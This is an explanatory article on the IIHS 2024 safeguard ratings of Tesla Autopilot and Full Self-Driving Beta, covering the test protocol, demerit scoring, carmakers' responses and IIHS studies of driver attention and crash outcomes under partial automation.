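# The IIHS Safeguard Ratings of Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

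## The rating program and the two Tesla systems it tested

The IIHS safeguard ratings grade how well a car with partial driving automation keeps its driver attentive and prevents misuse. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by car insurers, published the first set on March 12, 2024. It covered 14 systems from nine carmakers, including Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD), then still labeled "Beta". IIHS rated both Tesla systems poor, the lowest of its four grades. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), the IIHS release announcing the results, lists eleven of the 14 systems as poor, two as marginal and one, from Lexus, as acceptable.

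### IIHS and its leverage over carmakers

Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959 to support other people's work on road safety. A decade later it became a research organization itself under William Haddon Jr., a physician who had been the first federal highway safety chief. IIHS's *Who we are* also describes an affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which dates from 1972 and shares IIHS's mission and president, David Harkey. HLDI collects claims data from insurers with over 85% of the US private car insurance market and publishes losses by make and model. IIHS runs the physical tests, issues the ratings and studies how people drive and crash.

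According to IIHS's *Membership* page, more than 100 insurance companies fund the pair and together write 94% of US private auto liability premiums. Each company pays a share of the annual budget in proportion to its premiums. IIHS does not lobby. Insurers pay claims when cars crash, so they gain from fewer and milder crashes, and it is hard to see what they would gain from favoring one carmaker over another.

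IIHS has no legal power to order a recall or keep a car off the market, but carmakers know that buyers look at its ratings, so they design with its tests in mind. When it began rating crash protection in 1995, about half of the vehicles were rated marginal or poor. Since the 2013 model year, virtually all have earned a good rating in that original test. Seat belt reminders, which like the safeguards concern driver behavior, have improved more recently. IIHS (2025) reported that nearly three-quarters of the 2025 models it evaluated had good reminders, compared with 16% of 2022 models, the first it rated.

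These are IIHS's accounts of its own influence, and federal rules encouraged similar changes in some of these areas. Still, the general claim seems right. *Tesla, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, and more rated ‘poor’ in automated driving test ratings* (Krisher, 2024), an Associated Press report, also notes that carmakers follow IIHS ratings closely and often change their cars to comply.

### What the car does and what the driver must still do

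Partial automation combines two functions. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver has chosen, slows behind a slower vehicle to keep a set distance, and speeds up again when the way is clear. Lane centering continuously adjusts the steering to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Both use cameras, radar or other sensors to monitor the road.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. ACC or lane centering alone is Level 1, and the two running together are Level 2, or "partial automation." Mueller explains in *Advanced driver assistance* that at Level 2 the driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible for the car. At Level 3, the car does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the driver only has to be ready to take over. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does not count as automation on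 this scale because it steps in for a moment and then leaves the driver in full control.

A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed for long stretches. The driver handles whatever the system was not built for, checks that it is doing the rest properly, and has to be ready to take over at any moment. In 2020 IIHS warned that all the systems then on sale could fail to follow the road at an ordinary hill or curve.

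People are bad at supervising automation, and they get worse at it as the automation improves. They become less vigilant as they come to rely on a system that usually works, a problem commonly called complacency. A driver would keep watching a system that made a mistake every few minutes, but has very little reason to watch one that goes for hours without a mistake. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) summarizes research finding that as automation becomes more sophisticated and reliable, drivers tire, blink longer and more often, and let their minds wander. Driving also takes less physical effort, which makes it more tempting to text or check email.

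Some drivers believe the car can do more than it can, while others know its limits and still stop paying attention. Alexandra Mueller, the IIHS scientist who led the rating program, has stressed the second group. She said in IIHS (2022) that it is harder to stay vigilant while waiting for a problem than while doing all the driving. A clearer manual or a more modest product name might correct a false belief but would do little about boredom, which is a large part of the argument for building safeguards into the car.

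The crash that IIHS cites most often happened in 2018, when a Tesla Model X on Autopilot failed to detect the lane markings properly at an exit ramp in Mountain View, California, and hit a highway barrier. The driver, who died, had been playing a game on a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, blamed Autopilot's limitations, the driver's overreliance on it, and distraction.

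### Autopilot and FSD Beta in 2023

Both Tesla systems were Level 2, despite their names. Autopilot, the simpler one, combined adaptive cruise control with lane centering, which Tesla calls Autosteer. It followed the lane and the traffic ahead but did not stop for red lights. Loveday (2022) pointed this out in *IIHS Develops Ratings For Automation Safeguards, Mentions Tesla*, after prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with a felony for running a red light, reportedly on Autopilot, and killing two people.

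FSD Beta handled much more of the drive than Autopilot did, including city streets and intersections. In February 2023, Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 cars with FSD Beta because the system could enter intersections unlawfully or exceed speed limits on city roads if the driver did not intervene. Autopilot had no comparable problem because it was not designed to negotiate intersections.

On the highway, FSD Beta could change lanes without any input from the driver. GM's Super Cruise was the only other system in the IIHS group that did so. Autopilot as IIHS tested it did not, although by 2020 Tesla already had a feature called Navigate on Autopilot that could change lanes and leave the freeway unprompted in pre-mapped areas. In both Tesla systems, lane centering switched off if the driver made a small steering correction within the lane.

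FSD Beta made more of the driving decisions than Autopilot did, but the driver's duty stayed the same. If the research on complacency is right, FSD Beta needs stronger safeguards because it is more capable.

According to InsideEVs' *Tesla's FSD Recall Highlights Issue With Partial Automation*, Harkey drew a similar lesson from the recall, arguing that a fully attentive driver could have prevented everything it described. He called the names "Full Self Driving" and "Autopilot" misleading and said that Tesla lacked adequate safeguards to keep drivers attentive. IIHS published its first scores a year later. Its test protocol, *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), sets the same fixed time limits and pass marks for every carmaker. That is the best answer to a skeptic, who could fairly note that Harkey, the IIHS president, had made up his mind before the scores came out.

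### How IIHS came to set its own standard

The program grew out of design guidelines that IIHS issued in March 2020. Mueller and her coauthors had reviewed dozens of academic studies and recommended, among other things, that cars monitor the driver in several ways at once, escalate their alerts quickly, and leave lane changes to the driver. They also recommended that the driver and the car share the steering, and criticized Autopilot for cancelling lane centering after a minor steering adjustment. No manufacturer followed all of the advice at the time.

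On January 20, 2022, IIHS announced that it would turn this kind of advice into ratings, with Mueller in charge. None of the systems then on the market met all the pending criteria. IIHS hoped to publish the first results that same year but warned that supply problems in the industry made test cars hard to get. In February 2023 Harkey was still promising ratings "later this year", but they took another year to appear.

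IIHS, a private body, was writing these requirements because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, had no formal standards for such systems. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA work with SAE on performance standards for driver monitoring, partly to "prevent automation complacency". The NTSB also wanted NHTSA to rate the systems in its own five-star program. When IIHS announced its plan, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy praised it as a meaningful step (NTSB, 2022).

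Harkey gave the same reason when the results came out. "There are no federal regulations, nor is there good consistent guidance," he told Reuters, in a story Claims Journal published as *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology*. IIHS described a "regulatory void" to the Associated Press. NHTSA replied that it welcomed the research and would review it. Two years later, a report on fatal crashes involving Ford's partial automation still listed an overall lack of federal guidelines among the safety issues (NTSB, 2026).

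### Why IIHS rates safeguards and not driving ability

A safeguard rating does not measure how well a car drives. IIHS said in 2022 that the ratings would leave out, for instance, how well a system's cameras or radar identify obstacles. Mercedes-Benz, whose C-Class system earned a poor rating, told Reuters in 2024 that the method "does not assess the performance of the driver assistance systems" and instead covers safeguards against misuse. The company added that it took the findings very seriously.

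This describes the method correctly, but whether it is a defect depends on the rating's purpose. Krisher reported Harkey's defense that these systems began as bundles of safety features but now give drivers the chance to stop paying attention for a while. That new risk comes from the driver, so IIHS looks at what holds the driver's attention. The definition of Level 2 supports him, because it makes the driver the backup for every failure. However rare failures are, the car needs some way to keep the driver attentive. A test of driving skill alone would also miss that people tend to supervise a system less well as its driving improves.

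Even with that defense, Mercedes has a point. The danger on the road depends on how often the system makes a serious mistake and how often the driver fails to catch it, and IIHS tests features that bear on the second. A system with weak safeguards that rarely errs could, in principle, crash less than a well-guarded one that errs often, so the ratings can't rank cars by crash risk. They also can't settle Tesla's claim, repeated by Claims Journal, that a Tesla is about five times safer with Autopilot engaged than without it. Testing that claim requires crash data, and IIHS's own crash and insurance studies of other makes have found little evidence of a benefit from partial automation.

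BMW told the Associated Press that it differed philosophically with IIHS over how a car should monitor its driver. The BMW system that IIHS tested requires hands on the wheel and monitors the driver only through steering wheel sensors. BMW said its own tests had found no clear advantage in switching on the driver-facing camera. IIHS, by contrast, had favored combining several kinds of monitoring since 2020, because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road and a camera that tracks the head can also be wrong. This disagreement about evidence also bears on Tesla, whose cars sense the driver's hands through the wheel too.

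Ford disagreed with the findings but promised to consider them in future updates. The rest were mostly conciliatory:

- Genesis, Hyundai's luxury brand, said that it was adding a cabin camera to watch the driver's face and eyes, starting with the GV80 SUV that spring.
- Nissan said that it would keep working with IIHS, and Volvo supported the effort to reduce misuse.
- Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, said that it takes outside testing programs into account.
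- GM described Super Cruise as an enhancement to the driving experience, and not as a safety feature.

Tesla did not reply to Reuters' request for comment. Harkey told the Associated Press that carmakers were already preparing changes, many of which needed only a software update.

### One model, one software version

Each rating applies only to the specific model that IIHS tested, even if the carmaker sells a system of the same name in other cars. IIHS's results page, *Partial automation safeguards*, lists the 2021–23 Model 3 running version 2023.7.10 for both Autopilot and FSD Beta, so the ratings do not cover the Model S, Model X or Model Y. IIHS tested the two systems separately because its protocol allows a separate rating for each mode of a car's automation that has its own capabilities and demands on the driver.

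The software version matters more than it would in a crash test because Tesla can change the timing of an alert overnight, but not the car's frame. The protocol calls for the newest software available for the test car at the time of testing, so a rating may not apply to later versions. In December 2023, three months before the ratings came out, Tesla began Recall 23V-838, which changed Autopilot's software on about two million US cars. The version IIHS tested, 2023.7.10, predates the recall, so owners who had installed the update were already driving with unrated software when the ratings were published. IIHS acknowledged this in its release and said that software updates might lead it to adjust ratings. Harkey told Reuters that the institute would test the updated system.

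## How the safeguards are tested and scored, and how Tesla did

The 2024 protocol has ten numbered tests, several in more than one version. IIHS turns the results into grades in seven categories. Any grade below good adds penalty points, called demerits, and their total determines the overall rating.

IIHS tests the safeguards on flat, straight roads with clear lane markings, in daylight and dry weather. The car travels at the speed limit, or at 45 mph on a test track. Cameras film the road, the dashboard, the steering wheel and the driver, who announces each step aloud. IIHS times the alerts from the video. On public roads, a second employee watches the traffic from the passenger seat.

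IIHS runs every test except the one on lane changes three times and counts the worst trial. Between most trials, the driver gets out, locks the car and starts again. A car that catches an inattentive driver in only two of three trials therefore fails, which seems fair because the driver needed the alert in the third trial too. The tests are mild in other ways. Monitoring a driver with a cabin camera is easy in daylight, and IIHS does not test at night. None of the tests involves an intersection, so FSD Beta's grades cover only its behavior while following a lane and the traffic ahead.

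### Monitoring the eyes, head and hands

Tests 1 to 5 check whether the car notices where the driver's eyes, head and hands are.

- **Test 1, camera covered.** The driver covers the cabin camera, once before switching on the automation and once afterwards. With the camera already covered, the automation must either refuse to start or give an alert within 5 seconds of starting. If the driver covers the camera later, the alert must come within 10 seconds.
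- **Test 2, face obscured.** The driver's face is behind a thin cloth that still lets the driver see the road. The time limits are the same as for the covered camera.
- **Test 3, eyes down.** The driver's head faces forward, but the eyes look down at the center of the steering wheel. The car has 15 seconds to give an alert.
- **Test 4, head down.** The head tilts down along with the eyes, again with a limit of 15 seconds.
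- **Test 5, hands occupied.** The driver looks ahead but holds a foam block about the size of a smartphone in both hands, off the wheel. The limit is 15 seconds here too. Cars that sense hands through the steering wheel face a second version, which checks whether the alert still comes when the driver tries to deceive the sensor.

A system that monitors the driver's eyes, head and hands is rated good for driver monitoring. Monitoring two of the three earns acceptable, one earns marginal, and none earns poor. A car with a steering-wheel sensor gets credit for monitoring hands only if it passes both versions of Test 5.

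To get credit for monitoring the driver's eyes and head, a car must also pass both covered-camera tests and at least one of the two obscured-face tests. The protocol does not give a reason, but eye tracking works only while the camera can see the driver's face. If the automation carries on as normal with the view blocked, any driver who finds the tracking annoying can block the camera to avoid it. BMW's system is an example of how the rule works. According to IIHS, it noticed when the driver's hands were off the wheel but did not react when the driver covered the lens or their face, and it received a marginal grade.

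Both Tesla systems got a poor grade, so neither earned credit for monitoring the driver's eyes, head or hands. The Mercedes-Benz system did better, with a marginal grade, even though it has no driver-monitoring camera. Ford's two systems did best, with acceptable grades. They gave an immediate alert when the driver covered the camera lens or their own face, but did not detect that the driver's hands were busy.

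IIHS did not publish Tesla's results in the individual monitoring tests, so the reason for the poor grade is unclear. FSD Beta presumably detected something, because it responded in time when the driver looked down and held the foam block (Test 6, below). It could have sensed the driver's hands but failed the deception test, or tracked the driver's head but failed to react to a covered camera. GM's Super Cruise has the same odd combination of poor monitoring and timely reminders.

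### What happens when the driver ignores the reminders

In Test 6, the driver looks down, holds the foam block in both hands and ignores every alert for up to 35 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about two-thirds of a mile in 35 seconds. The results count toward two categories, attention reminders and emergency escalation.

For reminders, IIHS counts how many kinds of alert the driver gets and how soon. A light on the dashboard is one kind, a sound is another, and a vibration, a tug on the seat belt or a pulse of the brakes can also count. The thresholds, all measured from the moment the driver disengages, are:

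| Grade | Two kinds of alert | A third kind, or the start of an emergency slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Good | within 10 seconds | within 20 seconds |
| Acceptable | within 15 seconds | within 30 seconds |
| Marginal | within 15 seconds | not within 30 seconds |
| Poor | not within 15 seconds | does not matter |

Lexus Teammate, which got a good grade, gave audible and visual alerts after 4 seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link gave its first two kinds of alert after about 6 seconds but did not pulse the brakes until about 21, so it just missed a good grade. IIHS grouped FSD Beta with the Nissan system as doing almost as well as the best and graded it acceptable, but did not give its timings.

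Autopilot got a poor rating for its attention reminders. It was one of seven systems that did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. Both Tesla systems ran on the same car model and software version, so Tesla could probably have given Autopilot the faster reminders that Full Self-Driving had.

Emergency escalation covers what happens if the reminders don't work. IIHS looks for three measures:

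- The car begins to slow down within 35 seconds, either to a stop or to no more than 10 mph.
- It sends a call for help to the emergency services or a staffed help center.
- It locks the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive. The car has to keep steering and controlling its speed until the driver has taken over, and only then may the lockout begin.

A system with a slowdown, a call for help and a lockout earns a good grade. Two of the three earn acceptable, one earns marginal and none earns poor. GM's Super Cruise was the only system with all three. Each Tesla system had two, but IIHS did not say which. One was almost certainly the slowdown, because a lockout counts only once a slowdown has begun. The other would then be the call for help or the lockout, neither of which IIHS tests on the road. It asks the manufacturer to confirm them instead.

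### Lane changes, restarts and shared steering

Tests 7 to 9 concern how much the car leaves to the driver. Test 7 requires no driving, because IIHS checks the owner's manual or asks the manufacturer. A system gets a poor grade if it can change lanes without a deliberate action by the driver, such as using the turn signal or pressing a button, and a good grade otherwise. Harkey told Quartz that a car should not make a maneuver without some confirmation from the driver. FSD Beta and Super Cruise got poor grades, and the other twelve systems got good ones. Autopilot, which cannot change lanes without the driver's action, was among those twelve, and this was the only good grade that either Tesla system received in any category.

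In Test 8, the car stops behind another vehicle, which later pulls away. After a two-minute stop, ACC must keep the car stopped until the driver deliberately restarts it. In a second version, the stop lasts at least 10 seconds and the driver is looking down when the other vehicle leaves. The car must then remain stationary, either because it detects that the driver isn't looking or because its automatic restart has already timed out. IIHS reported that both Tesla systems set off again in both situations, and they got poor grades. Only BMW's system did the same. Seven of the 14 systems did not restart in either case.

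Test 9 covers cooperative steering. The driver gently steers to within 30 cm of the lane line, as if to avoid a pothole, stays there for at least 5 seconds and then lets go. The grade is good if lane centering stays on throughout. If it pauses and resumes by itself within 3 seconds, the grade is acceptable if the car makes the change clear to the driver and marginal if it does not. If the driver has to switch it back on, the grade is poor.

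Both Tesla systems and Super Cruise got poor grades, and the other eleven systems got good ones. The Tesla and GM designs differ slightly. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) explains that the Tesla driver has to reactivate the system. GM's can come back on its own, but only after the driver has returned to the center of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes with a delay.

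### Seat belts and crash-avoidance features

Test 10 has six parts. Two cover the driver's seat belt. The automation must not start if the driver is unbelted, and the car must immediately begin its attention reminders if the driver unbuckles during the drive. The other four cover AEB and the lane departure feature, which warns a driver who is drifting out of the lane or steers the car back. The automation must not start while either feature is off, unless it turns the feature back on automatically, and the driver must not be able to turn either feature off while the automation is running. A car is rated good if it passes all six parts, acceptable if it passes five, marginal if it passes four, and poor if it passes fewer.

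Both Tesla systems got poor grades, which means that each failed at least three of the six parts. Only two parts involve the seat belt, so each system must have failed at least one part involving AEB or the lane departure feature. IIHS published nothing more specific about Tesla here, so the grades don't establish that Autopilot kept driving with an unbelted driver. A car can also fail by switching the automation off without warning, as Volvo's system did when the driver unbuckled. IIHS considers such silent shutdowns dangerous because the driver may not realize that they have to take over.

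IIHS's descriptions of the requirements are also inconsistent. Its results page says that, for a good rating, automation features "cannot be used at speeds above 80 mph", but the protocol neither sets nor tests such a limit. In the list IIHS issued with the ratings in March 2024, that item instead said that the automation can't be used with the seat belt unfastened, a requirement that had been part of the plan since 2022.

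There is no sign of a newer protocol that would explain this. IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information*, which includes documents as recent as February 2026, lists only Version I from March 2024 for these ratings, and the results page links to the same version. Mueller's overview, which was current in December 2026, does not mention a revision either. IIHS may be planning to add a speed limit, or someone may have edited the web page without changing the protocol. Either way, the seat belt tests counted toward Tesla's 2024 scores and the speed limit did not.

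### Adding up the demerits

The table below gives the demerits IIHS assigns to each grade, with Tesla's results in the last two columns. IIHS publishes the grades but not the totals, so the totals here are calculated from its figures.

| Category | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor | Autopilot | FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Attention reminders | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
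| Emergency escalation | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Automated lane change | 0 | n/a | n/a | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| ACC restart | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperative steering | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety features | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **0–9** | **10–29** | **30–49** | **over 49** | **130** | **110** |

Any total over 49 demerits is poor overall, so the 50 demerits for safety features are enough on their own to make both Tesla ratings poor. IIHS gave no details about Tesla in this category, but both ratings would still be poor without those demerits, because Autopilot would have 80 and FSD Beta 60.

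FSD Beta received 20 fewer demerits than Autopilot, even though it does more of the driving. It received 25 fewer for giving earlier reminders and 5 more for changing lanes on its own.

The same calculation for all 14 systems, using the grades published by IIHS, gives this ranking:

| System | Demerits | Poor categories (of 7) | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | 21 | 0 | Acceptable |
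| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | 45 | 0 | Marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | 46 | 3 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | 50 | 1 | Poor |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | 65 | 2 | Poor |
| Ford ACC with Lane Centering Assist | 70 | 1 | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | 73 | 1 | Poor |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Distance Assist | 100 | 2 | Poor |
| Tesla FSD Beta | 110 | 5 | Poor |
| Lexus Dynamic Radar Cruise Control | 120 | 3 | Poor |
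| Volvo Pilot Assist | 125 | 3 | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | 130 | 5 | Poor |
| Genesis Smart Cruise Control | 140 | 4 | Poor |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | 143 | 4 | Poor |

Systems rated poor vary widely in how many demerits they received out of a possible 160. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0 missed a better rating by one point, while Highway Driving Assist 2 has nearly three times as many demerits as ProPILOT.

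### Did Tesla do worst?

The Washington Times (2024) reported that Tesla's systems "scored the worst", with poor grades in six of eight categories. Edmunds' *IIHS Gives Most Advanced Driver Assistance Systems a Failing Grade* is more careful, reporting that Autopilot had poor grades in six of eight columns, more than any other system, and that the Genesis had them in five. One of those columns is the overall rating, so there are seven categories. Each Tesla system was poor in five of them, and each Genesis system in four.

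So the claim holds for the number of poor grades but not for demerits. Both Genesis systems got more demerits than either Tesla system, and FSD Beta did better than five others. The Genesis systems failed all four of the most heavily weighted categories, including emergency escalation, where they took no action when the driver ignored repeated warnings. Two of Tesla's poor grades, for ACC restart and cooperative steering, added only 15 demerits together.

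Demerits reflect IIHS's judgment of the systems better than a simple count of failures does, because the count treats a car that never slows down for an unresponsive driver as no worse than one that changes lanes unprompted. The totals don't show that FSD Beta was the only one of the 14 systems without a single good grade.

### What the weights reward

The protocol lists the weights but doesn't explain how IIHS chose them. The large penalty for safety features does fit IIHS's argument elsewhere that nobody should be able to use partial automation without seat belts and AEB, because those are proven to work and there is little evidence that the automation improves safety. Still, the penalty can outweigh a system's other results. Both Ford systems had good reminders and the best driver monitoring in the group, and without the 50 demerits for safety features they would have been acceptable overall,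 with totals of 20 and 23. They are the only two of the eleven poor systems whose rating depends on that category.

Changing lanes without driver input earns 5 demerits, at the low end of the scale. It's a core principle of the protocol that the driver should initiate or confirm every automated lane change, yet a system that breaks this rule and gets no other demerits would still be rated good. A system could get poor grades for lane changes, ACC restart and cooperative steering, for a total of 20 demerits, and still be rated acceptable.

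More capable systems need stronger safeguards, but the scoring barely accounts for this. The time limits for reminders are the same for FSD Beta as for a basic lane-centering system, and FSD Beta's extra independence on the highway accounts for 5 of its 110 demerits. FSD Beta is rated poor mostly because of failures it shares with Autopilot.

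## What IIHS research found about attention and crashes

Grading cars on how soon they remind an inattentive driver makes sense only if reminders work. For Tesla, the most direct evidence is *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed how 14 people responded to Autopilot's alerts when each drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. The AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the trial, and IIHS paid for the analysis. The study was released as a preprint in September 2024 and published in *Transportation Research Part F* in May 2025, with the same main findings.

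### A month with Autopilot

None of the 14 drivers had used partial automation before. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road, then used the car as their own while cameras filmed their face and hands, the screen, and the road ahead.

The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, older than the version IIHS rated. Autopilot did not yet use the cabin camera to monitor the driver. It relied on a torque sensor, so a hand resting on the wheel did not count unless it also turned the wheel slightly. When the sensor registered nothing for a while, the alerts began:

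| Stage | On the screen | Sound | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small gray hands on a wheel, a request to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | None | Drives on |
| 2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Drives on |
| 3 | As in stage 2, with the flashing still speeding up | Two short tones | Drives on |
| 4 | Large red hands and a notice that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out |

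Drivers could end an alert by nudging the wheel, turning a scroll wheel on it, or pressing a stalk. If they did nothing, the silent first stage usually lasted 13 to 15 seconds before the first tone. Autopilot sometimes escalated faster, and in three cases it went straight from stage 1 to stage 4.

This sequence helps explain two of Autopilot's grades. IIHS wants two kinds of alert within 15 seconds of the driver disengaging, but the icon, message and flashing light are all visual, so they count as one kind. If the rated software kept the same timing, the first sound came too late to count as the second. The two emergency measures that earned Autopilot an acceptable grade for escalation were probably the slowdown and the lockout.

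### How drivers learned the timing

The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 alerts. All but 72 of the alerts ended in the silent first stage, and 16 escalated to a lockout. The rates below are the researchers' estimates per 1,000 Autopilot miles, and the lockout figures are counts.

| Week | First-stage alerts only | Escalated alerts | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
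| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26% and the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. This suggests that drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before it made a noise. If they had simply become more careless or more careful, both rates should have moved in the same direction.

The drivers' hand movements support this. The researchers looked at each alert and the ten seconds before and after it. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between week 1 and week 4. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. In both weeks, they took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel.

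Drivers' time looking away from the road, other than at the car's screen, rose by a smaller 9 points around these alerts, as did their time on activities unrelated to driving. A driver with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road, so the 33-point rise in hands-off time does not mean that attention fell by as much.

The alerts are also a poor measure of inattention. In 52% of the first-stage alerts with usable data, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Including these false alarms in the total hides much of the learning effect. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in week 1 but only 43% in week 4. Combined with the rates above, these shares imply that alerts with both hands off the wheel more than tripled, from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles, while false alarms became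 less common.

The study has serious limits. Only 14 people took part, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts mostly reflects one driver's behavior. Darkness, sunglasses and other problems left the researchers without usable eye data for about a third of first-stage alerts and more than half of escalated ones. They also examined only the periods around alerts, so they can't say whether drivers paid less attention over whole trips. Four weeks may also be too short for habits to settle.

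### What the learning effect means for the reminder grades

The driver in the IIHS reminder test ignores every alert, which drivers in the Autopilot study rarely did. Far more often they responded to an alert within a few seconds, and some then went back to what they had been doing. IIHS has good reason to test the rarer case, since a driver who doesn't respond at all is in great danger. But the test does not penalize a car that lets a driver repeat short lapses for hours.

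Quick reminders still limit how long each lapse can last, which matters because crash risk grows with time spent looking away. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) adds that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value. Drivers who adapted to a 15-second limit could presumably adapt to a 10-second one.

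The action required to stop an alert probably matters more than when the alert starts. Harkey said drivers will do exactly what the car trains them to do, even if "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". About 3% of the alerts in the Autopilot study ended when the driver moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. A driver can do that while reading a phone, whereas a system that tracks the eyes at least makes the driver look up. IIHS grades the required response under driver monitoring, so FSD Beta's acceptable grade for reminders should be read together with its poor grade for monitoring.

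Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier alerts and faster escalation might leave less time for distraction, though they say this needs testing. They also raise the idea of a car that tracks recent alerts and escalates sooner for a driver who keeps triggering them, a feature the 2024 protocol gives no credit for.

### Other evidence on attention

Unlike the Autopilot study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) compared assisted driving with ordinary driving. It followed 29 volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. In all three groups, drivers were more likely to eat, groom themselves or use electronics with Volvo's Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted.

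Two groups of ten drivers became more distracted while using Pilot Assist in the second half of the month. The remaining nine drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. They had newer software with improved attention reminders, but IIHS had also recruited them because they drove a lot on highways, so the study can't show whether the new reminders helped. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, and some may have done so because they wanted to do something else.

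CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Many People Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* (2022) covered an IIHS survey of regular users of Autopilot, Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. CBT News' *IIHS Study* reports that the survey included 600 people and that 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 53% of Super Cruise users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said they had experienced a lockout at some point. The comfort figures are self-reported, and the three brands may attract different buyers, so the differences don't show how each system affects its drivers.

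The evidence for cooperative steering, where both Tesla systems got poor grades, also comes from a survey. In November 2024, IIHS reported on 1,260 owners who watched videos of highway driving and said what they would do. One video showed the car passing a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and another showed the pickup weaving. Ford and Nissan systems stay on when the driver steers a little. Their owners were 40% less likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup, and 48% less likely beside the weaving one.

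Each side of that comparison included one brand with a hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, so hands-free driving alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Mueller attributes it to drivers hesitating to steer if they then have to switch the system back on. But the drivers were answering questions about imagined situations and had chosen different cars, so it is reasonable that the category carries only 10 demerits.

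IIHS's news releases from May to early December 2026 include no newer study of attention under partial automation.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Distraction might be acceptable if the automation prevented more crashes than it caused. IIHS and HLDI looked for such a benefit in Nissan and BMW cars but did not study any Teslas.

HLDI's 2021 analysis of insurance claims, summarized in IIHS (2024), found that 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and AEB had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding ACC or ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. Among 2013–17 BMW and Mini cars, those with warning and AEB had 13% fewer claims, and those that also had ACC had 25% fewer. BMW's partial automation brought no significant further reduction. However, insurance claims include many parking-lot bumps, which could easily hide a benefit on highways.

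*Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states. Jessica Cicchino, who heads research at IIHS, counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, the kinds that partial automation might prevent, and focused on freeways and similar roads. The Nissan results looked good at first. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than those with warning and AEB alone, and 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with only lane departure warning and prevention. Both results were borderline statistically significant.

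Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where people seldom use ProPILOT Assist and its lane centering works only behind another vehicle. If the system had been preventing the crashes, most of the reduction should have disappeared on these roads. The reductions were still 43% and 31%, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible.

Better headlights may explain part of the difference in lane-departure crashes. On freeways, that difference was larger in the dark than in daylight, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have headlights that IIHS rated acceptable instead of poor. Other IIHS research found about 15% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night with such headlights. That effect is too small to explain all of the 43% reduction in lane-departure crashes that Cicchino found after dark.

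Cicchino acknowledges that the low-speed check is weakened by mileage data that did not distinguish between types of road. If ProPILOT Assist owners did more of their driving on freeways, they would have had fewer crashes on slow roads because they drove there less, and the calculation would have understated any benefit on freeways. The Nissan result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit.

Cicchino found no significant difference in lane-departure crashes between BMWs with and without partial automation. She left out rear-end crashes because the BMWs with partial automation also had better AEB. Better AEB may also explain the lower claim rate that HLDI found for cars with ACC.

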